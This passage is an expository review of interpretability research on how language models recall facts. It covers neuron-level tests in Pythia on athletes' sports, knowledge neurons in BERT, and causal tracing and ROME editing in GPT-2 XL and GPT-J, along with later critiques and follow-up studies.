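The percentages also depend on the method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined this result and two other well-known cases in which researchers traced a task to a small part of a model. Small changes in how they removed the rest of the model changed the scores a lot. For example, replacing a component's output with its average deletes what differs between athletes but keeps what they share, such as the fact that the answer is a sport. The 85 percent therefore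 measures how well the simplified model tells three sports apart, and it could overstate how well the remaining parts would answer the prompt by themselves.

### Sharing Sanderson's neuron among athletes

The third post starts with the simplest way to detect a full name, which is a neuron like the one in the chapter. The Google DeepMind team guessed that large models know more facts than they have neurons, so they didn't expect a separate neuron for each athlete and tested a version in which athletes share neurons. They called it single-step detokenization because it turns several tokens into one person in a single step.

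Two neurons are enough to show the idea. George Brett played baseball and Andy Dalton played American football. Suppose the first neuron serves Jordan and Brett, and the second serves Jordan and Dalton:

n₁ = ReLU(michael + jordan + george + brett − 1), which adds basketball and baseball

n₂ = ReLU(michael + jordan + andy + dalton − 1), which adds basketball and football

The name Michael Jordan activates both neurons and gets two units of basketball, one of baseball and one of football, so basketball scores highest. The invented name George Jordan activates only the first neuron and gets one unit each of basketball and baseball. If every athlete had dozens of neurons, each shared with different people, the correct sport would score far above the others, and mistaken signals like George Jordan's would be weak.

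Such neurons read the names directly, so no MLP depends on another's output. Each neuron detects a person rather than a particular fact, so the same neurons should supply every fact the model stores about that person. The neurons that supply the sport should compute the AND themselves. Sanderson's neuron has all three properties, so tests of the shared version are also relevant to his.

### Cutting the paths between MLPs

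For each pair among MLPs 2 to 6, the team replaced what the later MLP receives from the earlier one with an average. The heads that read out the sport still received the earlier MLP's real output. Performance dropped significantly, especially when the earlier MLP was MLP 2. This would not happen if the five MLPs worked in parallel, so the later MLPs use something the earlier ones compute.

This result has another possible explanation. MLP 2 might do something trivial to every name, such as doubling the surname's vector, and the later MLPs might depend on that doubling. Cutting the path would then cause damage even though MLP 2 had added no information about the athlete. Google DeepMind concedes that the test rules out only the simplest form of the idea.

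### Nine facts about one player

The second test concerns the column of Sanderson's neuron, which can add basketball, the Chicago Bulls and the number 23 at once. All three are among the nine facts about Jordan that the team found Pythia could produce. The footnotes to the third post, which give the facts as Google DeepMind phrased them for the model, list the other six: his college in North Carolina, the NBA, the year he joined it (1984), the 1992 Olympics, the film *Space Jam* and his ownership of the Charlotte Hornets.

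The team switched off the neurons in MLPs 2 to 6 one at a time at the token "Jordan", by setting each to its average over all the athletes, and recorded how much the probability of each correct answer changed. They then compared the facts in pairs. If the same neurons supplied both facts, a neuron that mattered for one should matter for the other. The correlations were very low, except for a moderate one between the facts with answers 1984 and 1992, perhaps just because both are years.

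In this test, a single Michael Jordan neuron would have had a large effect on all nine facts, so it would have stood far apart from the other neurons in every comparison. The team also saw no relation in the scatter plots.

The evidence still covers only Jordan, and switching off neurons one at a time can give misleading results because other neurons may compensate, and may do so better for some facts than for others. The result also contrasts with the Obama neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, which seemed to be involved in answering many kinds of questions about him, though that experiment used a much stronger intervention. Perhaps some models have neurons for very famous people and Pythia doesn't have one for Jordan.

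### Which neurons compute the AND

The third test asks whether the neurons that supply the sport are the ones that detect the full name. It uses the non-linear excess, the measure that is 1 for Sanderson's gate and 0 for a linear function. With E for a neuron's average activity, the excess for Michael Jordan is

E(Michael Jordan) − E(Jordan with other first names) − E(Michael with other surnames) + E(all other names)

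The team combined about 100 first names with about 100 surnames. This gave only one name for the first term, about 100 for each of the middle two, and roughly 10,000 for the last.

A neuron can have a positive excess without computing anything, because an earlier MLP may already have detected the full name. The team therefore measured the excess before and after the neuron's GELU. The table uses ReLU and made-up numbers to show the difference.

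| | Michael Jordan | Only "Michael" | Only "Jordan" | Neither | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanderson's neuron, before ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Sanderson's neuron, after ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A neuron that passes on an earlier AND, before ReLU | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The same neuron, after ReLU | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Sanderson's neuron raises the excess from 0 to 1, so it computes the AND itself. The other neuron starts and ends with an excess of 1. For each athlete, the team added up the increases in excess across all the neurons, weighted by how strongly each neuron affects the sport through L16H20, and divided the sum by the total excess that reaches L16H20's probe. If detokenization happened in a single step, this ratio would be near 100 percent. The median was about 23 percent, so for a typical athlete most of the AND comes from intermediate steps.

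Google DeepMind calls this strong evidence but warns against relying on it too much. The measure is a difference of differences of differences, and the team made many subjective choices about which neurons to include and how to combine them, though the result seemed to hold under other choices. They also counted any negative excess before the GELU as zero, which might hide some real ANDs.

None of the three tests would be decisive alone, but they have different weaknesses and their results agree. The team concluded that single-step detokenization "seemed clearly false".

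### Why a basketball neuron can't read the names directly

If a model doesn't have neurons for people, it might have neurons for facts, such as one that responds to every basketball player. Such a neuron can't work on the raw sum of the two names. Before ReLU, its value is a number for the first name plus a number for the surname plus a constant, so

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

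because both sides contain the same numbers. If the neuron is active for the two real players, both terms on the left are above 0, so at least one term on the right must be above 0 too. The neuron then also responds to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan, whatever its weights are.

A model could avoid this by first scrambling the names. A hash function turns an input into a number that looks random, so similar inputs get unrelated results. In the team's second hypothesis, hash and lookup, the first few MLPs would do something similar, giving each full name a vector nearly perpendicular to those of all other names, including names that share a word with it. Later MLPs would look up the facts. If h₁ and h₂ are the scrambled vectors for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, each of length 1, a basketball neuron can use h₁ + h₂ as its memory key. The key's dot product with a name's vector is about 1 for either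 player and about 0 for Tim Jordan.

This gets noisy with many players. Suppose a third of the 1,500 athletes play basketball and the scrambled vectors point in random directions. The key is then a sum of 500 vectors. Since Pythia's vectors have 2,560 entries, the key's dot product with an unrelated name is typically about √(500/2560), or 0.44. With a threshold of 0.5, roughly one unrelated name in eight would activate the neuron. A model would need several such neurons, or better scrambling, to be reliable.

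Scrambling requires no knowledge, and even an MLP with random weights should do it reasonably well, so the facts would be in the lookup. This would also explain why different facts about Jordan depend on different neurons, since one neuron could respond to basketball players and another to people who play in Chicago. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) hand-constructs key-value memories that retrieve facts in a related way. This proves that an MLP can work like this, but not that training produces one that does.

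### Why pure scrambling fails too

If the early MLPs only scrambled names, no probe should predict the sport from their output better than chance, and accuracy should jump once the lookup begins. The team trained probes after each layer on 80 percent of the names and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was already about 50 percent on the sum of the name tokens, compared with 33 percent for guessing, and it rose fairly smoothly from there. A larger step between layers 4 and 5 suggests some specialization, but not the clean division the hypothesis predicts.

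Pure scrambling should also treat Michael Jordan and an invented name alike. But when the team made unknown names by recombining the athletes' first names and surnames, the MLPs produced longer output vectors for the known names, even in MLPs 1 and 2, where lookup should not have begun.

But the MLPs do break up the sum of the two names. For two athletes A and B, such as Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, the team swapped the surnames to get C and D, and then computed

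|MLP(A) + MLP(B) − MLP(C) − MLP(D)| / |MLP(A) + MLP(B) − MLP(C′) − MLP(D′)|

where C′ and D′ are arbitrary unknown names. If an MLP only adds up what it knows about each word, the top of the fraction is 0. If Tim Jordan has no more to do with the two players than any other unknown name, the ratio is about 1. Most of the MLPs scored between 0.6 and 0.7. After the team shuffled an MLP's weights at random, it scored only 0.2 to 0.4, so training seems to have made the effect stronger.

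This supports a weaker version, in which the early MLPs mostly scramble the names but also add some information about the sport, which later MLPs strengthen. Google DeepMind thinks the evidence broadly fits that version but calls it extremely hard to falsify. It fits a smooth rise in accuracy and would also fit a sudden one. MLPs are designed to be non-linear, so finding that they break up a sum is also weak support for any particular account of what they do.

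### The baseball neuron

While testing these ideas, the team found a neuron, L5N6045 (neuron 6045 in layer 5), that is more active for baseball players than for other athletes. Its ROC AUC is 89.3 percent, which is the chance that the neuron is more active for a randomly chosen baseball player than for a randomly chosen athlete from another sport.

The model also uses this neuron's output, which attention head L16H20 converts into a higher score for baseball and a lower one for football. Setting the neuron to its average activation raised the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which means the geometric average probability of the correct answer fell from about 85 to 75 percent. Setting it to zero, which is further from its usual activity, lowered that probability to about 57 percent. Pythia therefore relies on this neuron for baseball players but can usually name their sport without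 it.

The neuron works partly by amplifying a sport that earlier layers have already found. Its input and output weights point in partly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.456. When the team removed the baseball directions from its input, the neuron still separated the two groups with an AUC of 83 percent, so it must also respond to something else about these players.

One explanation is that the neuron recognises individual players. To test this, the team removed from each athlete's vector everything that lay in the space spanned by the other 1,500 or so athletes' vectors. The AUC was still about 60 percent, where chance is 50, which at first looked like evidence for a lookup. They later realised that it might not be, because if every player's vector is a shared baseball direction plus a lot of noise, the other vectors don't capture the shared direction exactly, and some of it survives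 the removal.

In news articles, the neuron responded to baseball and somewhat to other sports such as cricket. On Wikipedia, it also responded to "External" in "External Links" and to "goal" in "goalkeeping". A reader of the post suggested that it might respond to "goal" because the word is evidence against American football, which has no goalkeepers.

L5N6045, the baseball neuron, is the closest thing in the study to a neuron that stores a fact. It responds to many people and mainly adds one fact, whereas Sanderson's neuron detects one person and can add many facts about him.

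### Why the lookup may have no readable steps

In the fourth post, Google DeepMind argues that the failure to find a clear mechanism was to be expected. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help anyone work out what George Brett plays, so a model has to memorise each athlete separately. A network that recognises images can build on edges and shapes because many images share them. A list of arbitrary facts, Google DeepMind argues, has no comparable shared features for the intermediate steps to represent.

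Training only has to make the total correct. Suppose two neurons contribute the following amounts to the score for basketball, relative to their averages.

| | Michael Jordan | Tim Duncan | George Brett | Andy Dalton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 3 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Second neuron | −1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Sum | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

The sum separates the basketball players from the others perfectly, but neither neuron does so alone. The first neuron's value is higher for Brett than for Duncan, and the second's is higher for Dalton than for Jordan. The only complete description of either neuron is its list of numbers. A researcher could write down these lists for about 50,000 neurons without understanding anything new.

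The argument persuasively explains why a model doesn't need readable steps, but it doesn't prove that there are none. A model with a neuron that responds only to Michael Jordan would still represent him as a list of numbers, with one large entry, and training might produce such neurons for people who appear often in the text. The team also trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of integers and found them no easier to interpret. This supports the argument, but those networks had nothing else to learn, whereas a language model does.

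The team acknowledges that athletes' sports aren't completely arbitrary. Some names are more common in countries where a certain sport is popular, and an unusual surname may belong to only one famous athlete. This is why the probe reached 50 percent on the name tokens alone. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) found that in GPT-2 small, both "obe", from "Kobe", and "Bryant" seem to carry information about basketball. A model may not need an AND gate for a name like that.

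### Treating the lookup as a closed box

The team's best guess is that the early MLPs produce what they call multi-token embeddings. The early MLPs would supply a vector for a whole name, such as the two-token "Michael Jordan" or the three-token "Queen Elizabeth II", as the embedding table does for a single token. Later layers could then read the person's sport, team or profession from that vector with simple linear maps. When famous people share a name, the team guesses that the model either ignores the less famous one or combines their facts and uses the context to separate them later.

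An actual table of this kind would need 2.5 billion entries to cover every possible pair from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and most of those pairs aren't anyone's name. The comparison with a table works only because known names are a tiny fraction of those pairs.

If early layers mainly recognise names and similar units, their vectors should depend mostly on nearby tokens. In the last of the five posts, the team tested this by cutting the text before a token to at most nine tokens and comparing the resulting vectors with those from the full text. The vectors were very similar in the first layers, with cosine similarities above 0.9, and became less similar over roughly the first ten layers. But even in layer 0 the similarity was often below 0.95, and it was particularly low for punctuation and words like "and" and "of". So early layers specialise in nearby text but also use text further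 back.

Nanda and colleagues recommend studying what the vectors produced by the lookup represent and how later layers use them, without trying to explain how the early MLPs compute them. They consider this enough for most purposes, since researchers also use the ordinary embedding table without asking how each entry came about. They still took their result as evidence against the hope of explaining every part of a network. They write that they fell short of their main goal and essentially gave up after six to seven months of full-time work. They hadn't tried sparse autoencoders, but doubted that these would have solved the problem.

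### How far the results reach

The experiments cover one model and one kind of fact. The five MLPs have about 50,000 neurons, but the study tests only 1,500 facts, and the team points out that many different mechanisms could fit so little data. They expect other facts about people and things to work similarly, but not questions that require several steps of reasoning.

Later work supports part of this picture in newer models. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) repeated the probing on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and the sport became much easier to read between layer 2 and layer 7 or 8. But in these models, attention heads after layer 2 also affected how the vectors represent the sport. These heads may only be joining tokens, or they may take part in the lookup. Either way, the division in Pythia, where attention joins the tokens before the MLPs look up the sport, may not be typical.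 Few researchers have followed up the tests on individual neurons. In a later review, Nanda called the results fairly negative and wrote that he had seen little work build on the study, though it was still among the studies of factual recall he trusted most.

The study's findings support Sanderson's warning that a neuron rarely represents one clean feature, since even the baseball neuron it describes responds to "External Links". But the warning doesn't rule out single-step detokenization, in which many shared neurons each detect a few full names and add everything the model knows about those people. This hypothesis failed in Pythia because the lookup takes several MLPs that build on one another, and the facts about Michael Jordan don't come from the same neurons.

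## Whether facts are stored in the MLP layers

Sanderson and Sun open chapter 7 with the general conclusion that facts seem to be stored in the MLPs. This can mean that a model needs its MLPs to recall facts, that each fact sits in particular MLP weights (as "basketball" sits in one column of Sanderson's matrix), or that attention stores no facts and only moves what the MLPs supply.

An experiment can support one of these claims without supporting the others. For example, a component can be necessary for recall without storing the fact. Removing the attention in Pythia's first two layers ruined the model's ability to name an athlete's sport, most likely because it could no longer combine the parts of the athlete's name.

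Much of the best-known evidence also comes from old models: BERT (2018), GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-J (2021), an open model with 6 billion parameters.

### A handful of neurons per fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for single neurons that express a fact. They used the smaller version of BERT, which has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each, and gave it sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a hidden word. For each neuron they computed a score:

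score = w ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα = P(w) − P(0)

Here w is the neuron's normal activity, P is the probability of the right answer as a function of that activity, and P′ is its gradient. Dai and colleagues write only the integral, which they approximate in 20 steps. If only this neuron changes, the integral equals the difference on the right, which is how much the probability falls when the neuron is off. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.40 normally and 0.28 with the neuron off, the neuron scores 0.12.

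Neurons can score highly because of the wording rather than the fact. The team therefore used about nine wordings of each fact and kept only the neurons that scored well in most of them. This left 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact on average. The number is small partly because the team adjusted the cutoff for each relation until the average was between 2 and 5.

Switching these neurons off lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31 percent. A 29 percent fall would take BERT's probability for "Dublin" from 0.40 to 0.28, leaving most of it intact. The direction of the effect is unsurprising, since the team had picked the neurons for their influence on this probability.

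Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, while two facts with different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared 0.09. Some of the neurons therefore seem to respond to the relation rather than the individual fact. On sentences from the web, the neurons' average activity was 0.485 when the text contained both the subject and the answer (which was then hidden), and 0.019 when it contained only the subject.

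Dai and colleagues measured neurons at the blank, where BERT predicts the answer, and found most of those linked to facts in the top layers. In Pythia, the vector at the athlete's name already contains the sport after a few layers. If BERT works similarly, neurons at the blank may help express a fact that other parts of the network have already retrieved.

Another problem is that the same search also finds neurons for grammar. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied it to BERT's choice between "this", "that", "these" and "those". The search returned the same neuron for "these" and "those" with every noun tested. Another neuron came up for 93 percent of the nouns with "this" and 75 percent with "that". By the method's own measures, grammar was about as concentrated in a few neurons as facts were, and in the same top layers.

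Switching off the plural neuron made plural words like "several" less likely. But it also made "scattered" less likely, a word that is grammatical with singular nouns but usually comes before plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together. Switching off such neurons reversed the model's choice between the right and wrong form in at most 5.2 percent of cases. Niu and colleagues also cite an evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended new fact in 1.7 to 47.9 percent of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

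The search therefore finds neurons that influence a predicted word, whatever the reason for the prediction. Finding a neuron this way is weak evidence that it stores a fact.

### Corrupting a name and restoring one state

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing to try to find where in the network a fact first appears. The method runs the model three times on a prompt like "The Space Needle is in downtown".

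In the first run, the model works normally and predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its internal vectors. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", with a spread three times that of ordinary embeddings, so the model usually gets the answer wrong. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one internal vector to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector carried information the model needed. Two differences summarise the result:

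total effect = P(normal run) − P(noisy run)

indirect effect = P(noisy run with one state restored) − P(noisy run)

The model was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the earlier layers, restoration helped most at the last token of the subject, "le" in "Needle". Restoring the residual stream there at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of what the noise had removed. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

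The MLP figure comes from more than one layer. In practice, researchers using this method restore several neighbouring layers together, for example ten (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023, *Does Localization Inform Editing?*).

Meng and colleagues also restored a vector while holding the later MLPs at that token in their noisy state. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring one in the higher layers kept most of its effect. This difference between low and high layers did not appear when the team held attention in its noisy state instead. So in GPT-2 XL, restoring the name's vector in the lowest layers helps only if the MLPs in the middle layers can process it.

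This is good evidence that GPT-2 XL needs those MLPs for recall. It fits Sanderson's example, where the vector for "Jordan" contains the full name before the MLP and the sport after it. But causal tracing measures information in vectors while the model runs. It doesn't show which weights put the information there, and a result spread over ten layers can't single out one neuron.

### Writing a new fact into one layer

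To test the weights directly, Meng and colleagues tried to change a fact by editing a single MLP. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the MLP's second matrix W as a memory that turns one vector into another. The input k is the activity of all the layer's neurons at the last token of a name, and the output Wk is what the layer adds to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues call k a key. The term "key" can also refer to one neuron's input weights, but here it means a pattern of activity across the whole layer.

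The edit has three steps. First, the team computes k\*, the average pattern for the name after 50 short random texts. Then they search for an output v\* that would make the model give the new answer, with a penalty if it changes how the model completes "Michael Jordan is a". Finally they change W so that k\* produces v\*:

W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C describes which neurons tend to be active together in ordinary text, and the team estimated it from Wikipedia. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*), which equals v\*.

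Suppose we want the model in Sanderson's example to answer that Michael Jordan plays tennis. Only one neuron is active for his name, so k\* is 1 for that neuron and 0 for the rest. Let B be the basketball direction and T the tennis direction. If we leave out the correction by C, the formula adds T − B to that neuron's column. This changes the column from B to T and leaves the other columns unchanged.

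In a trained model, many neurons are active for a name, so the edit changes nearly every column a little. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons per layer and vectors of 1,600 entries, so W has about 10 million entries and the edit can change all of them. The change is still simple, because every column moves in the same direction, Λ, by a different amount. Other names get part of the change too. Without C, if the dot product of another name's pattern with k\* were one tenth of k\*'s dot product with itself, the layer would add 0.1 × (T − B) for that name. C reduces this interference for patterns that are common in ordinary text.

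The team built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements, and tested each edit in three ways. The table gives the results for 7,500 edits of GPT-2 XL.

| Method | New answer more likely than the old | The same with other wordings | Similar subjects keep their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Ordinary training on the new fact, one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
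| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method that did well on all three. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, but it still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy. Edits generalised best when made at the subject's last token in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18, close to where causal tracing had found the strongest effect.

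Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that middle MLPs store facts. They conjectured that any middle MLP could hold any fact and that the model adds up what several of these layers supply, without claiming that each fact has one fixed location.

A successful edit proves that the layer can hold such a fact, but not that it held the original. The search for v\* looks for any output that produces the new answer, and it can find one even if the layer had nothing to do with the old answer.

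### Good places to edit and places where facts sit

Hase and colleagues tested the link between tracing and editing one fact at a time. If facts sit where causal tracing finds them, an edit should work best at the layers where tracing gives a strong result for that particular fact. They chose 652 CounterFact prompts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact they measured the tracing effect at nine of the model's 28 layers and used ROME to edit each of those layers separately. They scored an edit by how much of the possible gain in the new answer's probability it achieved:

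rewrite score = (P after the edit − P before) / (1 − P before)

The tracing effect and the rewrite score had a correlation of −0.13 at layer 6, the layer ROME edits by default in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7 percent of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent. For many facts, the strongest tracing effect was outside the range of layers that ROME and its successor usually edit, yet the edits still worked.

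The 0.1 percent is striking, but the test left little variation in edit success for tracing to explain. ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer except the last, so much of the variation must come from failed edits at that layer. At the other layers almost every edit succeeded, and no measure can predict well which edits will fail when so few do.

Other results in the study make this objection less important. Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with three more editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer alone explained only 58.5 percent of the variation in edit success on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the edit had to restore the right answer after noise was added to the subject of the prompt, the task most like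 causal tracing. Results were similar in GPT-2 XL and when the team scored edits on other wordings of the prompt or on their effect on similar subjects.

Hase and colleagues suggest that causal tracing and editing test different things, but they don't conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing shows where a running model carries information about a fact, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. Hase and colleagues also suggest that an edit can override a fact stored in other layers.

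Suppose three layers each add 2 to the score for basketball, and we edit a fourth so that it adds 12 to the score for tennis. If the two scores are otherwise equal, tennis now leads by 6, and softmax gives it more than 99 percent of the probability the two sports share. The three original layers still add as much to basketball as before, so the edit outweighs the original fact without removing it. Chughtai and colleagues mention a similar criticism by Thibodeau (2022), that ROME may just introduce a "loud" fact.

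In the edited layer, the new weights W′ are the old weights W plus another matrix, so anyone who knew that matrix exactly could subtract it and recover W. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how to use the matrix's simple form to identify which layer was edited. While the matrix is in place, ROME replaces the edited layer's output for the name, but it doesn't change any information about the subject stored in other layers.

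If the best place to edit a fact needn't be where it is stored, the low correlations Hase and colleagues found between tracing results and editing success don't show that tracing identified the wrong place. ROME's success at editing doesn't show that tracing identified the right place either. That leaves the tracing results themselves as evidence that MLPs store facts, and they concern vectors, not weights.

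### What an edited fact leaves unchanged

If ROME had replaced the model's stored fact, related answers should change too. Niu and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL so that it would give Rome as the capital of Canada. The edited model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. ROME produced the requested answer in at least 96 percent of their tests on GPT-2 XL and all of their tests on Llama 2, but scored much lower on reversed statements and synonyms.

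An earlier evaluation, which Niu and colleagues extend, tested whether edited models also got the consequences of a new fact right. If an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should also say that he studied in Boston instead of Dublin. Editing methods scored about 50 percent on such questions, compared with about 90 percent on simple rewordings of the edited fact.

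Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge, and call the theory of knowledge neurons "at best, an oversimplification". They also ran causal tracing on grammatical sentences and found that the separation between early MLPs and late attention disappeared. Many of the factual examples lacked this separation too.

The failed reversals are a good reason not to say that the edited model believes Rome is Canada's capital. But language models have the same trouble with facts they learn in training. A model that learns "A is B" often can't answer questions about B with A, which researchers call the reversal curse. Chughtai and colleagues explain that this is to be expected because training on "A is B" strengthens a path that starts from A's name, while the reverse needs a different path that starts from B's. Meng and colleagues had also said that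 ROME's edits work in only one direction. An MLP could therefore store a link from Canada to its capital even if the model can't use that link backwards.

The toothache example is more of a problem for ROME. Before the edit, GPT-2 XL recommended a dentist for both phrases, so the edit changed only part of the original association. The model may have separate links for "toothache" and "tooth pain", or both may use a common mechanism that the edit bypassed. The result doesn't show which, but in either case the edited layer doesn't contain all of what we would ordinarily call the fact.

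### From the name to the answer

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the most complete account of recall in GPT-2-class models, following information through the whole network. It uses about 1,200 CounterFact prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. A typical prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". The paper identifies three stages of recall, called enrichment, relation propagation and extraction.

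In the enrichment stage, early layers add information about the subject to the vector at its last token. To measure this, the team used the model's output matrix to convert the vector into token scores, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens and counted how many also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For the football player Joe Montana, the top tokens in GPT-J included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 tokens matched. When the team used the average of the subject's token embeddings instead, only 4.1 percent matched in GPT-2 XL.

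The team then set the outputs of ten consecutive MLPs or attention blocks to zero at that token. Removing the early MLPs reduced the share of matching tokens by about 88 percent, while removing attention reduced it by less than 30 percent. Removing ten blocks is a drastic change that may also harm the vector in other ways, and a word from Wikipedia isn't necessarily a fact about the subject. Still, the large difference between MLPs and attention agrees with the results of causal tracing and the athlete study.

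Next, the last token takes in information about what is being requested, such as an owner. The team tested this by blocking attention from the last token to other parts of the prompt, over nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the words outside the subject reduced the probability of the answer by 35 to 45 percent. Blocking the subject reduced it by up to 60 percent, but in later layers, so information about the request reaches the last token before information about the subject.

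In the last stage, the model extracts the answer. For 68.2 percent of prompts, at least one attention block in GPT-2 XL wrote an update at the last token whose top-scoring token was the final answer, compared with 31.3 percent for MLPs. When an attention block extracted the answer, that answer had ranked only about 1,000th among the tokens in the subject's vector, so attention does more here than copy the highest-ranked token.

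### Facts in attention heads

Some attention heads contain links between subjects and answers in their weights. Geva and colleagues computed a grid for each head, similar to Elhage's OV circuit, that shows how much attending to one token raises the score of another. In 30.2 percent of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, at least one head's grid had the answer among the top ten tokens for one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2 XL, these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the network, and the heads where they appeared most often contained hundreds of them.

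A simple formula shows how a head can do this. Let p be a direction that represents Michael Jordan and B the basketball direction, both of length 1. If the head's value map contains the term

B pᵀ

then attending to a vector that contains p adds B to the result. Because a value map is linear, a head can't check for "Michael" and "Jordan" together as Sanderson's neuron does. But it doesn't have to if an earlier MLP has already combined them into p. In that case the MLP's weights recognise the person, while the head's weights hold the link to his sport. It would be arbitrary to say that only the MLP stores the fact.

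Small trained models confirm that attention can learn such links. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024), researchers trained a simplified attention layer on 64 facts, one for each combination of 16 subjects and 4 relations. Its error fell to zero. The model first learned which answers suited each relation, and only later which one belonged to each subject. A single attention head with softmax went through similar stages. These experiments don't show how much large models use attention to store facts.

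The evidence from the larger models is also limited. The grids use plain token embeddings, while a head in an upper layer receives vectors that many layers have already changed. Geva and colleagues call their method an approximation, and they didn't edit the links to see whether the answers changed. But *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) also finds knowledge in the value and output matrices of attention heads. This finding and the toy models make it hard to argue that attention only moves facts.

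### Several partial answers

In Pythia 2.8B, the model behind the athlete study, Chughtai and colleagues looked at the last step of recall more closely. They split each head's contribution to the final scores by the tokens it came from. For a prompt like "The Colosseum is in the country of", they found four kinds of contribution:

- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and add things associated with it, such as Italy or Rome. They do so whatever the question is. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some of them still add basketball.
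- Relation heads attend to "country" and raise the scores of many countries. Their output hardly depends on the subject.
- Mixed heads attend to both and combine the two effects.
- MLPs at the last token raise the scores of many countries, without favouring the right one.

None of these needs to give the right answer by itself. The table uses made-up scores to show how they can add up to it.

| Contribution | Italy | Rome | Spain |
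|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Mixed heads | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MLPs at the last token | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 6.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

The subject heads raise the scores of Italy and Rome equally, and the relation heads raise the scores of Italy and Spain equally. Only Italy gets a boost from both sets of heads, and softmax turns its lead into about 95 percent of the three answers' combined probability.

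The study covers the end of the process, so it doesn't contradict the finding that early MLPs enrich the subject's vector, but it makes it harder to say where the fact is stored. Some of the components that lead the model to output "Italy" raise the scores of all countries and contain nothing about the Colosseum. Others are heads with very narrow outputs. One subject head in Pythia, for example, adds basketball but no other sport. If researchers disabled one component, the others might still produce the right answer, and the researchers could wrongly conclude that the disabled one had played no role.

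Chughtai and colleagues found similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia models of other sizes. Their dataset was small and they wrote it by hand, so it can't show how common each kind of contribution is across all the facts a model can reproduce.

### How recall changes during training

The studies of factual recall in GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia covered only finished models. In *Time Course MechInterp* (2025), Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues tracked recall during the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer. They compared 40 snapshots, taken between 20 and 838 billion tokens of training, with the final model at about 2.7 trillion. The test set had 160 facts on topics such as capitals, company headquarters and film directors, including the sports of 12 athletes.

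For each fact, the team traced back from the predicted token and kept the components whose contribution exceeded a threshold. They then sorted these components by how general they were. The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 out of 1,024 (11 to 41 percent). Heads that were active across whole sentences were the largest group from the start and overlapped most consistently with those in the final model. More specialised heads appeared later, and the number that contributed only to the answers of particular facts rose from 11 to 99.

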